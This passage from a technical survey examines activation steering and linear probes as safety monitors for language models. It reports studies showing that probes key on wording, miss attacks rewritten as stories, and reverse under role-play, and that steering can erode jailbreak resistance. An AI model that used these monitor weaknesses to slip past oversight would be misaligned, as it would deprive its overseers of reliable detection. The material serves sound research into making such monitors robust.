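| Refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

Part of the largest figure may come from how the benchmark categorises behaviour. "User retention", one of the social behaviours that worsened most consistently, covers replies that foster a friendship with the user, for instance by answering as if the model were human. Joad and colleagues counted a model's denial that it is human as a kind of refusal, so a model that has lost its refusal direction may have stopped pointing out that it is a program. The side effect would then be a loss of refusal that the benchmark puts in a different category, rather than a sign that two concepts overlap. This explanation works less well for flattery, which also increased.

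Of 990 off-target changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared entanglement. If every change counted equally towards that figure, the typical harmful change was nearly twice as large as the typical beneficial one. This imbalance could arise even if safety behaviours don't depend on one another. A score that starts at 90% can fall by 90 points but rise by only 10, so almost any disturbance to a well-trained model would tend to do more harm than good.

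The side effects also depended on how the steering vector was computed. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against inventing facts, adding a principal component made it contradict its source text less often, while adding a difference in means made it do so more often. The side effects therefore seem to come from the particular vector rather than from the concept itself, which makes them weak evidence about how the model arranges its concepts.

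Siu and colleagues could reduce entanglement by steering only when a prompt resembled those for the target behaviour. This is useful in practice, but it works by leaving other prompts unsteered, so it doesn't show that the vector affects only one concept when the developer applies it.

### Side effects that appear only under attack

Whether a steering vector seems to have side effects also depends on the test prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests. They distinguish three kinds of specificity that such steering should have. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it still refuses harmful requests. Robust specificity means it still refuses harmful requests that use a jailbreak.

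The five methods the researchers tested mostly preserved general abilities and refusal of plainly worded harmful requests. But resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models, even when the data used to build the vector included justified refusals.

One of the methods tries to separate wrongful refusal from justified refusal. It computes one direction from harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses and another from harmful requests, then removes from the first its projection onto the second. The resulting vector is exactly perpendicular to the direction for justified refusal, but steering with it still weakened resistance to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests would also encourage it to answer the jailbroken request.

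A similar gap could affect privacy. Suppose a developer steers the assistant to share harmless facts, such as Dana's return date, and confirms that it still withholds her diagnosis when the manager asks for it outright. The assistant might still reveal the diagnosis if he asked under a pretext.

### Shared concepts or a crude push

Side effects could arise because the directions for two behaviours overlap. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, but they did not test it. Alternatively, a steering vector could disrupt the model broadly or change its general style.

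Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, provide the most detailed evidence on side effects. They defined 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative, giving examples and disclosing uncertainty, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each. They then steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B along every direction that reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for. Another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

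Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. These side effects don't result from just any disturbance. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this control covered only six combinations. *Angular Steering* (2025) similarly reports that rotating activations within a plane spanned by two random directions had little or no effect on behaviour in five of six models.

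A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, so these effects are not mainly specific links between concepts. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative, explanation and step-by-step help, or more terse. In answers from unsteered models, the main pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance, so the behaviours vary fairly independently in ordinary use and steering makes them move together. Some behaviours also changed a great deal whichever behaviour the researchers steered. The affected behaviour accounted for 34–49% of the variance in the size of the effects, and the steered behaviour for only 5–15%.

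Both explanations are probably partly true, since about half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern. For privacy, the style effect is an obvious confound. A vector that makes answers terse would reduce leakage, because a short answer has less room for a diagnosis. It would also leave out details the manager needs, which would look like a conflict between privacy and helpfulness.

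Many side effects were not mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Overlap between two directions can't explain this by itself, because cosine similarity is symmetric.

Later layers can make the side effects of steering asymmetric even when the two steering directions are orthogonal. Suppose the model represents A along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1), and a later layer turns these into (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). If the first entry of the result determines how much of A appears in the answer and the second how much of B, steering one unit along A raises B by 0.5, while steering one unit along B lowers A by 0.5.

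In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, cosines between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that a vector would leave refusal unchanged. The earlier *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the cosine with the refusal direction did predict how much a vector weakened safety, but it tested jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues measured refusal on ordinary and borderline requests. Given Goyal and Daumé's results, the cosine could plausibly matter for one test and not the other.

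Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested whether a side effect is inseparable from the effect that a developer wants. They took vectors for behaviours such as power-seeking and searched for a unit vector r to remove from each vector v:

v* = v − (r·v)r

The search favours an r whose removal restores refusal of harmful requests without increasing refusal of harmless ones, and keeps the model's outputs on the target behaviour close to those under v. In three models, the corrected vectors prevented most of the loss of safety and kept most of the intended effect.

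Much of the side effect therefore came from a removable part of the vector. In two of the three models, however, attacks were less successful on average with the corrected vectors than with no steering, so v* must itself have strengthened refusal. The search favours this because it continues to lower the safety loss after refusal has returned to its original level. The experiment shows that developers can choose which side effect they get, but not that two concepts are independent. It also produces two vectors, v and v*, with nearly the same effect on the target behaviour, so that effect cannot be used to tell which of them is the concept's own direction.

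### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effects can never single it out. Let o(h) be the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token, when the activation at some layer is h. For a small enough push,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

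The matrix J, called the Jacobian, says how fast each logit changes as each entry of the activation changes. Suppose some vector v₀ has no effect to this order, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same first-order effect as v, since we can add any multiple of v₀ to v without changing that effect.

For example, suppose activations have two entries and the only logit is their sum. Steering with v = (2, 0) raises the logit by 2, while steering with v₀ = (1, −1) leaves it unchanged. The vectors (3, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 3) differ from v only by multiples of v₀, so they also raise the logit by 2. The last has a cosine of −0.32 with v, so it points partly the opposite way.

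The algebra is correct, but it applies only if a suitable v₀ exists. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation. Llama 3 8B has far more tokens than entries, so the shape of J does not guarantee that any nonzero vector has exactly zero effect. J also changes with the prompt, so for v and v + v₀ to be equivalent in general, Jv₀ must be zero for every prompt, which is a much stronger condition than being zero for one.

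Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that J has many nearly ineffective directions in practice. To estimate how many, they collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the dimensions along which these varied noticeably, finding about 60 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, 200 activations can span at most 200 dimensions, so this method would show no variation in at least 95% of Llama's dimensions, whatever the model was like. The method also measures the directions in which activations vary, but the argument is about the directions in which changes affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions match.

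Even if such directions exist, the argument leaves one part of the steering vector unique. In the example, each of the four vectors is the sum of (1, 1), which is perpendicular to v₀, and a multiple of v₀. The shared part, (1, 1), produces the whole effect. It could be called the true direction, but that depends on which vectors count as perpendicular, and Park and colleagues showed that a model's predictions don't determine this.

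### Testing the experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then compared answers steered with v to answers steered with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, using classifiers to score how strongly each answer showed the trait. The average difference in scores was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

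This result would be the same if v were the only direction that controlled formality. Both sets of answers contain the full effect of v, so the comparison shows only that a random addition has little effect on formality.

Another test, on several kinds of prompt, found differences of about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these to the classifiers' higher variance on such traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so higher variance would make a given difference look smaller, and these cases may be real failures of equivalence.

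Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this more directly by measuring how far v moved the next-token logits from their unsteered values, and how much further a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them.

| Trait | Qwen: adding v | Qwen: adding the perpendicular vector too | Llama: adding v | Llama: adding the perpendicular vector too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
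| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

A vector with Jv₀ = 0 would have left the logits almost unchanged. The random perpendicular vectors moved the logits about as far as v did in Qwen and 54–84% as far in Llama, so they are evidently not the ineffective vectors that the proof describes.

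Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. In Qwen, the ratio of the two effects was 0.67 to 0.73. But replacing v is a bigger change, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, which makes the distance between them about √2 times the length of either. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is within the range found in Qwen. The lower ratios in Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence that some directions matter less than v.

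The paper's most striking result comes from comparing v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32 across the ten combinations of trait and model, yet the measured effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

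Equal effects mean little if both are small, and here there is reason to suspect that they were. Scale the principal component to the length of v, and it equals −0.54v + 0.84u, where u is perpendicular to v and just as long. Suppose v raises the sentiment score by s and u raises it by e. If effects add up, the principal component can match v only if

−0.54s + 0.84e = s

which gives e = 1.83s. A leftover direction would have to influence sentiment almost twice as strongly as the direction that the researchers built for the purpose. If s is close to zero, the match requires no such coincidence.

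The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. If the component raised the sentiment score, its reverse would lower it, and the comparison would have failed if the calculation had returned the reverse. Some cosines are negative, so Venkatesh and Kurapath evidently did not choose the signs to agree with v. Yet the effects were similar in all ten cases, which is much easier to explain if neither vector had much effect. They report that steering shifted the traits in the intended direction, but to make the comparison convincing, they would have to report how far each vector moved each trait from its unsteered level.

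Other studies support their conclusion better than these experiments do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of wording the training prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Joad and colleagues found eleven distinct directions that all made Gemma refuse nearly everything. Several directions can evidently control the same behaviour, whether or not any direction has no effect at all.

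The differences between such vectors may matter more to a developer than what they share. Two vectors could make the assistant equally discreet about Dana while only one also stops it from giving her return date. A test that measured only leakage would give both the same score.

### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering fails for many behaviours, so researchers have looked for signs in the training activations that a vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points to consistent, well-separated training examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

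SNR = ‖μ‖² / (spread of the positive examples + spread of the negative examples)

Here μ is the difference between the two class averages, and the spread of a class is the sum of the variances of all the activation entries. In the opening toy example of withholding and sharing, μ was (4, 3), so ‖μ‖² is 25. Each class has a variance of 1 in each of its two entries, so its spread is 2 and the ratio is 25/(2 + 2) = 6.25. If the examples in each class were twice as far from their average, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, but the steering vector would be the same.

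Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the difference between the model's logits for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. The ratio correlated with this slope at 0.76, and at 0.74 after they adjusted for differences between datasets or between layers. Part of this correlation may come from the length of the difference μ. If the steering strength multiplies the unscaled μ, a longer μ gives a stronger push at each setting and also a higher ratio. But length can't fully explain the correlation, because the average cosine between μ and the individual differences, which doesn't depend on length, also correlated with steerability, at 0.63 to 0.82 in the six models.

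*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviours, the size of the average difference between positive and negative activations did not predict how strongly the steered answers expressed the trait. This seems to conflict with Bhattarai and Alhanai's result, but the measure leaves out the spread within each class, which the signal-to-noise ratio includes. The study also scored written answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai used multiple-choice questions. A vector might reliably shift the choice between two given answers with little effect on free text.

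To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known target direction and many overlapping distractors. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the target direction. It correlated at only −0.33 with the number of active distractors, and hardly at all with how much the directions overlapped. They infer that steering works when the training examples recover the true direction.

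That inference does not establish whether a direction found in a real model represents the concept alone. The artificial data was built with one true direction, and only the target differs systematically between the two classes. In real examples, a confound can differ just as consistently. If only the cases that call for withholding information mention an illness, the ratio will be high, but the vector will combine illness with privacy. Good separation doesn't guarantee control either, as Galeone and colleagues found.

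These measures predict only the intended effect. Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast side effects without steering the model. They fitted a matrix W that predicts later activations from earlier ones in ordinary text, and a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast side effect of a steering vector v on that behaviour is

r·(Wv)

Unlike a cosine, this formula can give different values for the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A. For the side effects it predicted would be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less accurate at predicting which effects would be largest than predictions based on how easily each behaviour changes alone.

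A developer could use the same method with a privacy vector and a helpfulness probe to estimate whether making the assistant more discreet would also make it less helpful. Ong and colleagues found that using the true change in activations instead of Wv improved the forecasts only slightly, so most of the remaining error came from the probes. The accuracy of the developer's estimate would therefore depend mainly on how well the probe detects helpfulness.

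## Tests of whether probes are reliable detectors

A developer trying to catch conflicts like Dana's would run a probe on every request the assistant receives. Most of these requests would differ from the training examples in topic, length and style, and very few would involve a conflict. A high AUROC on held-out examples is only weak evidence that the probe would work under those conditions.

### Probes that learn wording

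Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using the activation at the last token in the last layer. They studied seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets. For a harder test, they trained each probe on harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on three datasets it had not seen.

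They reported a resulting drop in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but the size depended heavily on the new dataset's contents. On Dolly, where every prompt is harmless, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points. On HarmBench and AdvBench, where every prompt is harmful, it fell by 56 to 99 points. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, regardless of content. The table gives the share of prompts that three of the probes flagged as malicious.

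| Model and malicious training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

A misplaced threshold could explain at most part of the low catch rates. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. For the Gemma probe in the table, 10.2% of the Dolly prompts outscored every HarmBench prompt, so its AUROC on these two datasets was at most 0.898. It could have been anywhere below that, because results at one threshold don't determine the full ranking.

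The next experiment tested whether the probes had learned phrasing instead of meaning. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on malicious prompts still flagged 63–92% of these cleaned versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts, the probes flagged at most 17% of them.

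| | Phrasing of the training attacks | Other phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | About 99% flagged | 0–43% flagged |
| Harmless request | 63–92% flagged | 0–17% flagged |

Phrasing mattered far more than harm. The comparison is rough because the probes behind the top-right cell were trained on different data. The cleaned prompts may also be near-copies of training prompts, which would make them especially easy to confuse with attacks.

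Other results support the same conclusion. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the familiar datasets. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were 94–98% accurate. The probes raised false alarms on 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Yet the models could recognise harm that the probes missed. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether prompts were harmful, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset tried.

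A conflict probe could fail in the same way. If most of its training conflicts contained a phrase like "told me in confidence", it might flag a harmless request that contains the phrase and miss the manager's question about Dana. Rewording also changed the predictions of the moral theory probes.

### What broader training fixes

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections of attacks and ordinary prompts. They held out one collection at a time, trained a probe on the rest, and measured how well it ranked the held-out attacks above a fixed pool of harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.983 on AdvBench and 0.809 on HarmBench. The narrowly trained probes for the same model had caught at most 42% of AdvBench attacks and 29% of HarmBench attacks. Variety in the training data probably explains much of the improvement, although the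 measures differ and some of the other collections may resemble AdvBench.

David and Fomin also added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply with "Input is" and then "malicious" or "benign". The system reads the activation at the end of the instruction and then discards the instruction, so the reply to the user stays the same. In Llama, this raised the average AUROC from 0.898 to 0.936. An instruction to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it to 0.934, while an irrelevant fact about the ocean made no difference. David and Fomin conclude that the gain comes from asking the model to classify, and that the instruction doesn't need to mention harm.

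The "A" and "B" result answers only part of the criticism. It shows that the gain doesn't depend on words such as "malicious" in the instruction, but not what the probe had learned from the prompts themselves. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness.

The results for Gemma 4 12B are also relevant to whether a concept has one direction or several. The average cosine between the directions for different collections of attacks was 0.18 without an added instruction and 0.90 with a request to classify. The request also made directions from the other collections much better at ranking the held-out attacks, raising the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93, although adding an irrelevant sentence helped about as much. Depending on where they read the activations, researchers could conclude that maliciousness is one concept or many, and the same may be true of privacy.

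Changing how the probe represents its input can also help. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) represents activations relative to a set of anchor examples. This raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 when a probe trained on one mathematics dataset was used on another. On shifts between two safety datasets, average AUROC barely changed (0.779, compared with 0.783 for ordinary probes).

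### Probes in a deployed system

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. In one test, they hid attacks in prompts that were full of computer code and up to a million tokens long. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to classify the same requests.

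| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks rewritten by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
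| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The first probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens that each score 10, and the other 999,980 tokens score 0. The average is 0.0002, which is too low for any sensible threshold. If the probe instead averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, the attack scores 10. But a prompt this long has about a million such runs, so some harmless passage is more likely to score high by chance. This may be why the second probe raised so many false alarms on long prompts.

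The selected probe also takes an average over each short window of tokens and keeps the highest, but it learns how much weight to give each token. It performed well on long prompts without being trained on any. Training a related probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases and passed uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of requests sent to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone. They also report that such a combination can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement over Flash is less certain than the saving. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

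These results show that a probe can be useful outside the laboratory, at least for cyberattacks. But the selected probe missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, so the results don't show that it can withstand a determined attacker. Conflicts may also be harder to detect in long prompts than attacks are. An attack can be contained in one passage, but the conflict over Dana depends on both her note and the manager's question, which might be thousands of tokens apart. Taking the highest score over short windows would help only if the activations in some window already combined information from both.

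### Probes that ignore the governing rule

Privacy depends on how a request relates to a norm, so a detector has to take both into account. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors do this, using written rules. For 20 areas such as data protection and finance, they computed a difference-in-means direction between cases that comply with a regulation and cases that violate it. They then changed the rule in the text, recomputed the direction and tested it again. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.2 1B.

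| Text given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case and the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case and a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 |

The probe worked equally well without the rule, so it must have relied on the case alone. In this benchmark, cases that break a rule tend to sound bad, and even a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914. Before the experiment, Sadhu and colleagues aimed to beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but did so in only 11.

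They then built a test in which neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to tell whether the rule was broken. Each of its 200 sets pairs two rules with two cases in every combination. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep them for at least 90 days. A company that keeps records for 400 days breaks the first rule and obeys the second, while one that deletes them after 30 days does the reverse. Each rule and each case therefore appears in one violating pair and one compliant pair.

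A classifier based on word counts scored exactly 0.500 on this test, as the design guarantees. The difference-in-means probes scored 0.50 to 0.54. The best probe trained on the test's own data was nonlinear and scored 0.67. A guard model that receives the rule as part of its input scored 0.535.

The probes may have done poorly because the models had not yet worked out the answer when the probes read their activations. When a language model had to judge the same cases with a single token, it scored only 0.507, but when it could reason step by step, it reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets. If this explanation is right, a detector for privacy conflicts might need to read activations after the assistant has reasoned about who may know what.

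Such a test would suit privacy well. It could pair each of two norms about a medical note, such as "only payroll may see this note" and "only line managers may see this note", with a question from payroll and one from the manager. A probe that reacts only to medical notes, or only to managers, would score 0.5, which is chance.

### Directions that change meaning in a conversation

A probe can also fail because its direction comes to represent something else. Lampinen and colleagues found that their ethics and factuality probes flipped after an "opposite day" exchange. They measured such changes with a margin, which is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over a set of questions. If the right answers to two questions score 3 and 2 and the wrong ones score −1 and 0, the margin is 4 + 2 = 6. A negative margin means the probe favours the wrong answers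 overall.

The flips seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a conversation where the model made claims about the spiritual power of chakras, the margin became negative for questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while it still answered 95% of general science questions correctly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect on the readings.

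Similar changes occurred even when the conversation being replayed had been written by another model. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so a probe tested on a small model could seem more stable than it would be on a larger one. Steering along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

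Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations and read the activations at a "Yes" or "No" that they had supplied themselves, so their experiments don't show how often such reversals would happen in ordinary use. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) cites several other studies in which probes for truth shifted with the premises or instructions in the prompt.

Some directions are more stable. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. In every model, the probes still separated the two ends of all four scales from the second to the tenth turn of a conversation, although the gap for interest and impulsivity was smaller than in the first turn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that earlier probes failed to detect falsehoods when models played any of 15 characters who deny established facts, but that a new probe separated truth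 from falsehood in these cases.

A reversal would be especially damaging to a conflict detector that takes the smaller of a privacy score and a helpfulness score. Suppose both scores are 5 at the start of a conversation, and the detector flags a conflict when the smaller score is above 3. If the user then persuades the assistant to play an office gossip and the privacy score falls to −5, the smaller score is also −5. The detector would flag no conflict, even though the assistant had become more likely to reveal Dana's diagnosis.

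### Control tasks

A probe may work on new data because of what it learned in its own training rather than how the model represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

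| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The linear and nonlinear probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

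*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The activations may contribute too, for instance by making each word easy to identify. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A probe can reuse a label it memorised for a word because the same word appears many times in a dataset, but a request to an assistant seldom appears twice, so the probe can't use memorised labels on new requests.

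*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. To control for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between the activations and the labels. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

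A conflict probe could use topic in the same way. Suppose half of the requests are medical and half are about schedules, and 80% of the medical requests and 10% of the scheduling requests involve a conflict. A probe that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.85. A control probe trained on conflict labels shuffled within each topic would score about the same, so only the real probe's improvement over that score would be evidence that it detects conflicts.

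### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The main criticism in Belinkov's review is that researchers train a probe separately from the model, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. The review describes experiments in which researchers removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at its original task. Removing a property that probes could read easily did not always make the model much worse.

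*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how a probe can combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. It breaks activations into features and compares those that matter most to a truth probe with those that matter most to the model's own true-or-false answers. Removing 16 features that mattered to both changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's reading almost five times as much as removing the shared ones.

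A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would require every safety probe to pass a necessity check. Researchers usually test a direction by checking whether it detects a behaviour and whether steering along it changes the behaviour. According to the proposal, this isn't enough, because a strong push along a merely correlated direction can also change what a model does. Researchers would also have to ablate the direction, and rely on it only if the behaviour then became less common.

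The check compares the ordinary difference in means with a version computed after removing the direction along which examples within the same class vary most. That direction often reflects a confound such as length or formality. If the two versions have a cosine of at least 0.80, the check uses the ordinary one, and otherwise it uses the adjusted one. It then ablates the chosen direction at every token and raises a warning if the behaviour doesn't fall by more than chance would explain. In Gemma 2, ablating the ordinary refusal direction raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while ablating the adjusted one lowered them by 17.

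The author tried this check on 22 test cases from four model families, covering refusal and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed and gave a warning in the other five. A case seems to count as having a working direction if ablation succeeds, and the check itself performs the ablation, so the perfect result is largely built in. The check does predict which version of the direction to use, but the author chose the 0.80 cut-off after seeing the data. The post has not been peer reviewed, and the author presents the cut-off as a proof of concept that may not carry over to other behaviours.

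Ablation also can't fully establish that a direction is necessary. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removed a probe's direction in models trained on sequence tasks. This reduced accuracy more than removing any of 200 random directions along which the activations varied about as much, so the direction mattered, but the information it carried remained in the activations. An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may hold redundant copies of the information or a later layer may restore it.

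Whether a probe has to pass such a check depends on its purpose. If the developer wants to change how the assistant handles conflicts, a direction that the model doesn't use won't help. Even one that it does use may not be the best choice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, in each of three models, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering it. Because many vectors can have the same effect, a successful intervention would not identify a unique direction for conflict.

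A probe used as a detector only has to identify conflicts correctly. It could rely on information that the model ignores, as long as that information stays correlated with real conflicts. Assuming that it will is risky, because further training could change how the model makes the decision without changing the probe's reading.

### False alarms when conflicts are rare

Suppose 0.5% of requests contain a real conflict, and a probe catches 90% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 500 contain a conflict and the probe catches 450. It also flags 5% of the other 99,500, which is 4,975. Only 450 of its 5,425 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if a share π of requests contain a conflict, t is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

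πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The probe in this example would score very well on a benchmark, with an AUROC of about 0.98 if each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The number of false alarms depends mostly on f, as the table shows for the same 90% catch rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 requests | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,975 | 8% |
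| 1% | 995 | 31% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 82% |

At a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%, however, David and Fomin's linear probe for Llama caught an average of only 31% of attacks from unfamiliar datasets. It caught 50% when the model was asked to classify prompts as malicious or benign, but only 22% when the labels were "A" and "B", although its AUROC was almost the same. A conflict probe that matched the best of these results would miss half of the conflicts, and about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

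Thresholds may also need to change with the setting. Sadhu and colleagues found that a direction could carry over to new areas while its threshold did not. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

A second stage can remove many false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews each of the probe's 5,425 alarms, keeping 95% of the real conflicts and rejecting 95% of the false alarms. About 428 real conflicts and 249 false alarms would remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but a request that misleads the probe may also mislead the reviewer.

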